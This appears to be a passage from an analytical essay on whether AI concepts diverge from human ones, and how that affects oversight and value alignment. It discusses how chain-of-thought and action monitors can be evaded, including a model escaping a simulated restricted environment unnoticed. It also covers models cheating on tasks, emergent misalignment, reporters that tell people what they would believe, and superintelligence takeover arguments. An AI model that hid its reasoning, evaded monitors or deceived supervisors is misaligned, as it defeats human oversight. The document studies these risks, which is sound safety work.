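Another experiment suggests that even if a model has human-like concepts of character, people may not be able to see what it is learning about character from its training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with dark associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Its bad behaviour was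 of a recognisable kind, but nobody could have predicted it by reading the numbers.

This is fairly good evidence that human concepts of character influence how language models generalise. It is also weak evidence against the idea that more capable models drift away from those concepts, because Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

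But this result complicates the assumption that human-like concepts make a system safer. A model with no concept of a villain might have learned only to write bad code. Human-like concepts make a system's generalisations easier for people to understand, but they can also help it generalise from bad training as readily as from good training.

### Instructions for options people can't imagine

All of these experiments concern actions that people can describe and judge. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks what happens when a superintelligent system has options that fit our concepts badly or not at all. He assumes the system sincerely follows its instructions, so the difficulty is knowing what instructions to give.

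Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, so he imagines ants that have got humans to serve them. In one version, the humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. When a disease arrives, the colonies die, because no ant could have asked for medical research. In another, the humans want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden one.

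More careful instructions bring other problems. If the humans may study disease but act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug. If they may do whatever the ants *would* want if they understood, someone has to decide what that is. Conitzer imagines a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences concluding that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. An ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature, so there may be no fact about what the real ants would want.

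The adult with the two glasses of juice faces a mild version of this problem. The child wants the tall glass, but would presumably be happy with either after learning about volume. The adult can reasonably go by what the child would want later, because the child will grow up and, unlike the ants, be able to say whether that was right.

More feedback wouldn't necessarily help. If a new option has no similarity to anything people have rated, then c is 0 in the formula for ratings, and so is the predicted value, whatever the ratings were. A well-designed learner would detect its own uncertainty. In the example with s = 1 and p = 0.2, the variance of its prediction is 0.4 when c is 0.6, but stays at 1 when c is 0. The learner could then stop and ask people about the option, but in Conitzer's scenario they wouldn't understand the question well enough to answer it.

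Conitzer considers several reasons why the comparison with ants might not apply. AI might surpass us only modestly, so people could still follow its ideas with enough time and help. He doubts this, partly because people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He finds it more realistic that AI could become dangerous through a few special abilities while its general understanding stays limited. He thinks current alignment methods may suit that case much better.

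The argument is weaker if people can evaluate an option's consequences without understanding how it works. Patients accept antifungal drugs without knowing the chemistry because they know what it means to get well. Ants might also have some concept of a thriving colony, and a system that could translate that concept into its own terms could use the drug on their behalf. This wouldn't help if people lacked the concepts to understand the consequences. It also wouldn't help if an option satisfied the concept people gave the system but violated something they cared about and had no way to mention, as with the anteater farms.

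## Supervising a system whose reasoning people cannot follow

Conitzer's ants could not have followed the research behind an antifungal drug, but they might have noticed that their colony had stopped dying. People who supervise an advanced AI system could be in a similar position. They can check its results, read the reasoning it writes down, or ask it what it knows. Checking results only requires recognising success. Reading the reasoning also requires a common language, and asking questions works only if the system can express what it knows in human concepts, whatever concepts it uses itself.

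### Checking a result without following the reasoning

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was, roughly, that if you can undo such a rule in a small region around every point, you can undo it everywhere. To check the local condition, you test whether the rule's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches volumes near a point, is the same non-zero number at every point.

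Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the social media post in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in July 2026. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable 5. If u stands for 1 + xy, the rule turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

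Anyone can check that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, u is −1/2, so the first number is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and the other two are zero. Since three inputs share one output, the rule has no inverse. Yet a brief calculation confirms that its determinant is −2 everywhere.

Finding the rule was much harder. A determinant built from polynomials of this size could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, and the three polynomials have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the rule.

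People could be sure the result was correct before they understood it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it with the proof-checking program Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the rule, but not why those terms have the coefficients they do.

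Tao's post derives those numbers from a fairly simple idea. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear expressions, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, which give the three inputs. An extra condition keeps the linear part distinguishable from the rest when the cubic changes slightly, so the rule can be undone locally. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step, but at least in his reconstruction, the concepts are ones mathematicians already had.

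Most theorems can't be verified by a short calculation, but proof checkers such as Isabelle and Lean can also handle long arguments. They accept a line only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. These rules apply whether or not a person would have thought of the line, so a proof checker would check an argument built from alien concepts the same way.

Shared concepts still matter for the statement being proved, because a proof checker lets people ignore how the system thinks only after they have stated exactly what they want. Suppose someone wrote the Jacobian conjecture in Lean but forgot the condition on the determinant. The function that squares a number would then count as a counterexample, because 2 and −2 both give 4, and the checker would accept it. In mathematics, people can usually catch such mistakes because the statement is short and they wrote the definitions.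 Nobody has a comparable definition of "this software will not harm its users".

### Judging work that no program can check

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding intended behaviour even where people can't efficiently judge it. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Tests could show that the code works in the cases someone thought to check, but not what else it does.

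Research proposals are hard to check because finding out whether an idea is good can take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of proposals. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Even professional researchers often disagreed when judging proposals. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards for judgments they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. On those pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and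 GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. A score that low could be partly bad luck, but Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. A model like this could mislead a human supervisor it was assisting, because its errors would all push in one direction.

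The low scores could mean that AI systems have a different concept of good research, but they could equally mean that the systems are worse at recognising what people mean by it. TASTE can't distinguish between these explanations because its only standard is what people prefer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a little more evidence. It compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that those ideas were weak, rather than brilliant ones that people had overlooked, though human reviewers might not have recognised a brilliant idea.

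AI agents have done much better on alignment problems where researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure all ten. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these failures. So a lack of good measurements may limit the use of AI in alignment research more than a lack of ability does.

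### Why people can read a chain of thought

If a supervisor can't judge a model's result, the reasoning behind it may help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is doing. The model may need to write its reasoning down on hard tasks, and it may still tend to do so on easier ones.

Transformers need to write down intermediate results during long chains of reasoning because information passes through their layers in only one direction while they work out the next word fragment. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a task has 300 steps, each of which depends on the previous one and takes two layers. The model can do at most 30 steps before it has to write, so it must record its progress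 at least nine times to finish.

Any mind built as a transformer, however alien its concepts, must pass some of its reasoning through the text it writes, but people may not be able to understand that text. In principle, a model could use English words with entirely different meanings. Korbak and colleagues think models instead tend to use the text much as people would, because models learn from so much human writing. Models that cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack", and an automated monitor, usually another language model, can flag such passages.

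A readable chain of thought may still leave things out. A model could write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. A chain of thought that shows no sign of harm is therefore much weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

Several changes in training or design could make the text less useful:

- Reinforcement learning gives a model no particular reason to keep its working in clear English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on results drifted away from it.
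- Developers might reward reasoning that looks good. The text could then become more reassuring without the model behaving any better. Rewarding only the final answer can have a milder version of the same effect, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs could let a model pass its internal activity back to earlier layers without turning it into words. Such a model might not have to write down any of its reasoning.

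The first of these is the closest to a divergence in concepts, and we would expect it if the convergent abstraction hypothesis is true. By contrast, a model that reasons without words could still use only human concepts.

### Monitoring in 2026

*Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This is less demanding than requiring the chain of thought to be a complete record of the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading chains of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. But supervisors who depend on chains of thought have more to lose if they stop being informative. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports on research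 suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

In March 2026 the outlook for supervising models by reading their chains of thought was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote there, even when told to. Such models will also have trouble keeping things out of their chains of thought.

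By September there was more cause for concern, because the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that its chains of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate that followed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. He had also co-written "Chain of Thought Monitorability", which asked developers to measure and report this kind of decline.

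UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the main results.

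One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

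The 40-minute result seems to reflect growing ability rather than a change of concepts. In the 60-layer example, a better model might need one layer for each step instead of two. It would then need to write down its progress four times instead of nine, but it would still use the same concepts. Similarly, a person who learns to do long sums in their head becomes harder to supervise, even though they are using the same arithmetic as before.

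OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this interpretation. Models that predicted text better in pretraining could reason further without writing, and so could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI acknowledges that these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

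Supervisors can monitor a system's actions without access to its reasoning, but this also gets harder as systems become more capable. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

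The institute got that figure by testing a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and the model refused to take part in 64% of the runs. If it made an attempt in all the others, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. So watching actions still works to some extent, and seems to work best where a system has to do a lot to cause harm.

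### The diamond in the vault

If supervisors cannot settle the matter from the results or the reasoning, they can ask the system directly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why the answer might be useless even if the system has the information.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. Another part searches for actions that lead to a video the owner would like. Suppose it finds a plan after which the diamond has been stolen but the camera shows a picture of it still in place. The predicted video shows nothing wrong. But to predict it correctly, the predictor probably had to keep track of both the theft and the picture, so the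 information that the diamond is gone is probably somewhere in its internal activity.

The owner therefore trains a third part, the *reporter*, to read that activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for a large set of training examples. Two very different reporters could do well on these examples. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

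| What happens | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows a picture of it | Yes | No | Yes |

The owner wants the direct translator but can't easily train for it. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and in 20 of them the camera footage misled the people who supplied the answers. The human simulator matches all 10,000 answers and the direct translator only 9,980, so training favours the simulator. If the owner could find and remove the 20 bad examples, both would score 100%, and training wouldn't favour either. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two reporters differ only where people are wrong.

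Even if the predictor thought about diamonds exactly as we do, the reporter could learn to tell people what they would believe anyway. A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours makes this problem worse, because honestly translating what the predictor knows becomes harder while imitating what people would believe stays about as easy.

A reporter's complexity can be measured by the length of the instructions needed to build it. To illustrate with invented numbers, a human simulator might take 1,000 lines, because it needs a model of how people interpret videos. A direct translator might take 50 lines if the predictor has a variable for the diamond's position, because it only has to look that variable up. It might take 5,000 if the predictor models the vault as a vast number of moving atoms, because it then has to specify which arrangements count as a diamond in a vault. A training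 method that favours simpler reporters would produce the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents implies that a translation exists if "diamond" is a natural enough concept, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that translation. A commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with alien concepts could work out what people mean by predicting their answers. The human simulator is a serious problem for this suggestion too, because the AI would learn to give the answer a person would give, even when that person had been fooled.

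### Attempts to get honest answers

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a plausible way it could still produce a human simulator. One proposal is to give AI assistants to the people who label the examples, so that they make fewer mistakes. The reporter could then learn to simulate a person with assistants, and would fail on anything that could fool them both. Another is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's thinking should take more computation than looking up an answer. The penalty stops working if the translation itself takes a lot of computation. In early 2022 the center ran a competition for new ideas, which drew 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes, but no proposal was a full solution.

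Later researchers looked for truth inside language models without relying on human answers at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They trained a probe to assign a probability p to a statement and q to its negation, choosing weights that minimise

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

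The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

False answers can meet these conditions too. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also disbelieves that it isn't, so the human simulator's answers would score just as well as true ones. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the conditions don't single out knowledge. In the paper's experiments, adding a character's opinion to the text could make the method pick up that opinion instead of the correct answer.

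Other results are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained probes only on Alice's questions, then used them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's questions and Bob's, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than any in the probe's training data. The models apparently still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. A direct translator would need to generalise as these probes did. But people could answer these questions using their own concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a model's ontology were very different from ours.

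Developers can also train a model to be more honest, for instance by rewarding it for confessing to misbehaviour. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats honesty training as one of five sources of information for supervisors. Taylor, the lead author, writes in a LessWrong summary that most of this work is at an early stage. Many of the 25 experts interviewed thought honesty training could become central to oversight if models no longer need to write their reasoning down. The difficulty is much the same as with the vault. Developers can reward honest answers only where they can tell which answers are honest, and they have to hope the model will also be honest where they can't.

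In Taylor's personal view, people can usually catch today's systems deliberately doing something bad, sometimes because the systems admit it. Flaws that a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find. Even an honest model can't confess to these, and the same may be true of a concept that affects its behaviour but that it can't put into words.

### Separating divergence from capability

Different kinds of oversight fail for different reasons. We can see this by imagining one system whose concepts drift away from ours while its abilities stay the same, and another that becomes more capable but keeps human concepts.

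| Kind of oversight | Concepts diverge | Only capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Checking formal proofs | Little effect, provided people can state what they want proved | Little effect |
| Judging results or watching actions | Weaker where the consequences themselves are hard to describe | Weaker, because the work gets more complex and harm can be subtler |
| Reading the reasoning | Weaker if words lose their usual meanings | Weaker, because a model has to write less and can control more of what it writes |
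| Asking the system | Much weaker, because translation gets harder and imitation doesn't | Weaker, because more questions are beyond what people can check |

The table is partly a judgment, since nobody has run such a clean comparison. Almost everything researchers measured in 2026 belongs in the right-hand column. Models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, control their text better and get past action monitors more often, all of which could happen in a system that used only concepts familiar to people. Taylor likewise calls general capability growth the dominant problem for oversight. The experts interviewed for "Loss of Oversight" disagreed about how common non-human concepts will be and how much they will matter.

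Taylor recommends an experiment to track whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether that change makes it harder to train tools that read the model's internal activity. To rule out greater capability as the cause, researchers would also need a comparison model whose capability improved by a similar amount while its concepts stayed the same.

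## Training networks to be more human-like

Developers can try to bring a network's concepts closer to ours by training it to match a record of how people see things, such as judgments of which pictures are alike or recordings of brain activity. In vision this has worked quite well and often makes networks more accurate too, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a model easier to align.

### Learning from the odd one out

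The most developed method is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. *Nature* published the work in November 2025. AligNet uses a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on features like background colour and texture, according to Lampinen and Greff (2025) in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*.

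When someone shown a fox, a cat and a starfish picks the starfish as the odd one out, their choice implies that the fox and the cat are the most similar pair. The public THINGS dataset has 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned vision models on THINGS, the models overfitted and nearly always became worse at learning new categories. AligNet avoids this by using the human choices to train a teacher model, which then makes similar choices about far more pictures.

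The teacher is an existing vision model, SigLIP-So400m, with its weights frozen. The researchers add only a matrix W and a list of constants b, which turn each representation x into Wx + b. The similarity S of two pictures comes from multiplying the matching numbers in their new representations and adding the results. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that the teacher treats i and j as the most similar pair is

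exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

If the similarity is 3 for the fox and cat and 1 for each of the other pairs, the teacher picks the starfish with 79% probability. Training adjusts W and b until these probabilities are close to estimates of how often people would make each choice, so the teacher also learns which choices people find difficult. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, which preserves the fine distinctions the model could already make. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model could get much above 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

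The teacher then sorts over a million ImageNet pictures into clusters. The researchers draw two pictures from one cluster and one from another, record the teacher's three probabilities, and repeat this ten million times.

Finally, they fine-tune other vision models, the *students*, on these synthetic judgments. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, training minimises

Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ*‖².

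The first part is zero when teacher and student agree, and would be about 0.78 if the student gave the fox and starfish 58% and each of the other pairs 21%. The second part penalises the student's weights θ for moving far from their original values θ*.

The researchers tested seven student models on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. The table shows how often the models made the same choice as most people.

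| The three pictures | Students before | Students after | A single person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from the same category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The students could beat a single person because the target was the majority choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

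The students also became better at other tasks. With one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. All the students also improved on all four tests that used different kinds of examples for training and testing, such as teaching a model "dog" with Dalmatians and testing it on poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

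But the human judgments explain only part of these gains. As a control, the researchers repeated the process with a teacher they hadn't fitted to human choices. Most of the improvement in learning from few examples remained, so it came mainly from copying a strong teacher. The human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount. They had a much larger effect on human-likeness. One student's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 34.9% to 47.5% with the control teacher and to 60.5% with the human-like one.

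The results also bear on whether models diverge from people as they improve. Among three sizes of the same image classifier, the largest agreed least with people's choices about pictures from different categories before AligNet training (35.5%) and most afterwards (68.6%), so its size didn't prevent it from learning human-like similarities. Without any such training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 61.3% of these choices, compared with 55.0% for the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the opposite result if greater general capability always made models diverge from people.

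### Showing a network where to look

Another method, *harmonization*, trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used players' maps of nearly 200,000 pictures from the ClickMe game. The network's own map shows how much its score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training minimises

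λ₁ × (difference between the two maps) + classification error + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights).

Before comparing the maps, the method puts them on the same scale and keeps only areas of above-average importance. It compares them at several levels of blur, so the network's map doesn't have to match the human one pixel by pixel.

A vision transformer's match with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level at which people match one another, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. The network also became more human-like in a way the training hadn't directly targeted. When Fel and colleagues hid most of each picture and gradually revealed the important parts, the harmonized network's accuracy improved at a rate closer to that of people.

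The evidence on adversarial changes is harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. Smaller changes fooled a harmonized network (14.69 on average) than a network of similar design trained specifically to resist such attacks (23.95), but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate. Successful attacks on harmonized networks also tended to alter parts of the picture that people use to recognize what it shows, such as a monkey's face, which should make the changes easier to notice.

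That last result may follow almost directly from the training. The attack uses the network's sensitivity to each pixel to decide what to change, and harmonization trains that same sensitivity to match human maps. The attack was also fairly weak, with three steps per search, so a stronger one might have found smaller changes. The multi-resolution defence also looked robust until Zhang and colleagues attacked it more carefully.

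Harmonization also seems to make networks more similar to brains. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez et al., 2023) found that six harmonized networks predicted neurons in monkeys' IT better than any of 135 other networks, including much more accurate ones. However, the data came from only two monkeys, which saw 14 pictures each, and the neurons were in areas that respond to faces. People playing ClickMe tend to mark animals' faces, so harmonized networks may have had an advantage that wouldn't extend to the rest of IT.

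### Language models and moral judgments

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trained a model on people's ratings of how they experience words through their senses and movements. The model's average similarity to human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.41. Training in a question-and-answer format hardly helped, which suggests that a model can practise answering questions about human experience without reorganising its representations much.

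Other researchers train networks on brain recordings. The models that Merlin and Toneva trained to predict fMRI scans improved most clearly on tests of grammar and meaning. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI also helps models predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the models must have learned something besides the quirks of fMRI. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes adding brain data to the training of large general-purpose models, on the hypothesis that brain activity contains information about human thinking that never appears in what people write or do.

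Merlin and Toneva mention a hope among researchers that brain-like language models will be safer and more trustworthy, but their own tests cover only language. The nearest thing to a test of safety-relevant behaviour is older and gave a disappointing result. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four small language models on fMRI recordings of people judging how wrong various actions were, on a set of written moral questions called ETHICS, or on both.

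Adding brain data to the training didn't reliably improve the models' moral judgments. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% on the easier ETHICS questions after training on both ETHICS and brain data, compared with 79.0% after training on ETHICS alone, but DeBERTa did worse with the brain data. Adding brain data also didn't significantly increase the models' similarity to the brain, which for BERT-large went from 0.217 to 0.213. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgments. Even if the models' judgments had improved, that would have been limited evidence about safety, since a model can answer a moral question correctly and still act badly.

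The same gap exists in vision. It is useful that AligNet's student models make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, but an image model has little opportunity to pursue a bad goal. A face-recognition system that works better in poor light is more useful to whoever controls it, whatever they use it for.

### Likeness that stops at the test

Training a network on human similarity judgments could make it more human-like only on the pictures and tasks those judgments cover. There is some evidence against the most extreme version of this worry, because AligNet's student networks also matched people much better in experiments with other pictures and other tasks, such as arranging pictures on a screen by similarity. In one experiment, a student's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.056 to 0.748.

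Within single categories, AligNet clearly improved the match for pictures of animals and cars but had no clear advantage over simpler methods for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that this is because the THINGS dataset contains fewer examples of those. Concepts like consent and deception are even further from anything in it.

Human-likeness also has several aspects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) separates how people perceive small differences, how uncertain they are, which cues they use and which parts of a picture they rely on, and notes that a model may match some of these better than others. AligNet barely changed how models judged small distortions in pictures, and made one model significantly worse at part of that test.

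A network could closely match every human similarity judgment and still keep an alien concept. Suppose one unit in the last layer has a value of 0.1 when the alien concept applies and −0.1 when it doesn't. The unit changes the similarity of any two pictures by only 0.01, which would hardly affect the training. A later step could multiply the unit's value by 100 and base a decision on it. Lampinen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when a feature that their network was using didn't show up in a similarity analysis.

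### What a more human-like network might lose

A network that copies people may also copy their mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is full of contradictions and that representations may differ between individuals and cultures. Their method learns something like an average, which seems harmless for judgments about foxes and starfish. But a model trained the same way on judgments about fairness could treat the majority view of some online volunteers as the human view.

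Even if the training worked perfectly, the network would still have some human weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that altered pictures that fool the best networks often fool people too, and argues that making networks more human-like won't solve the problem of adversarial attacks.

Making networks more human-like can also make them less capable. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that increasing model size, training for longer and other changes that usually improve classification made models' perception less human-like. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since AligNet and harmonization each increased both human-likeness and accuracy. But on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, AligNet gave little or no benefit to SigLIP2, the newest and strongest of the models that learn from captioned pictures, and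 sometimes made it worse. Models that are already very good may gain less from human judgments.

Training networks to be more human-like is likely to reduce performance most on tasks that people aren't good at. Linsley and colleagues point out that the non-human strategies of accurate vision networks may be valuable for analysing biomedical images. If a scan shows early signs of disease in a place where doctors never look, a network trained to look only where doctors do would miss them. Similarly, forcing AlphaZero to group chess positions as grandmasters did might have removed the ideas grandmasters later learned from it. Developers would then have to choose between a system that people understand more easily and one that works better, and commercial pressure would often favour the second.

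### Testing whether likeness helps alignment

The most relevant evidence so far is about interpretability. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no significant link between how well they did on standard tasks and how easily people could interpret them. But ease of interpretation was strongly correlated with how much a model agreed with people about broad similarities. With only six models, some other difference between them could easily explain this correlation. If making a model more human-like did make it easier to interpret, AligNet would be a practical tool for safety researchers.

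An experiment could settle this by varying how human-like otherwise identical models are. Researchers would train one copy of a model on real human judgments and a control copy on the same judgments in scrambled order, as Merlin and Toneva did with brain scans. They would also have to check that the two copies were equally capable. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs that clearly differed in brain similarity but were about equally good at predicting words.

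The researchers would then need to confirm that the first copy was more human-like on concepts outside its training data, including some that matter for safety. Karpov and colleagues' study shows why this step is necessary.

Researchers should measure how well alignment itself succeeds. They could plant the same fault in both copies and measure how often auditors find it without knowing which copy they have. They could also teach both copies a rule about acceptable behaviour from the same few examples, then test them in unfamiliar situations. Wynn and colleagues' value-learning experiments, which kept the learner's similarities fixed, suggest that the more human-like copy would do better.

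Such a study would have to be fairly large. If auditors found the fault in 50% of the control copies and 70% of the more human-like ones, researchers would need about 90 independent audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also include some faults that depend on concepts people don't have, and use several base models, because AligNet's effects varied so much from one model to another.

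## Whether safe behaviour needs human-like motives

If developers can't make an AI system's concepts human-like, or would lose too much performance by doing so, they could accept the difference and ask how much is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent system with strange motives would almost certainly kill us. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic after writing his reply, thinks a system could be fairly strange and still safe, as long as people don't let it run the future on its own judgment.

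In his reply, Carlsmith counts a motive as human-like if it uses human concepts, whether or not any person would have it. A system that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand the word, would therefore have a human-like motive and could still be extremely dangerous.

### From strange drives to extinction

Carlsmith summarises the book's central argument roughly like this:

1. Anything like current training methods will give an AI system a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour.
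2. What such a system most wants is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

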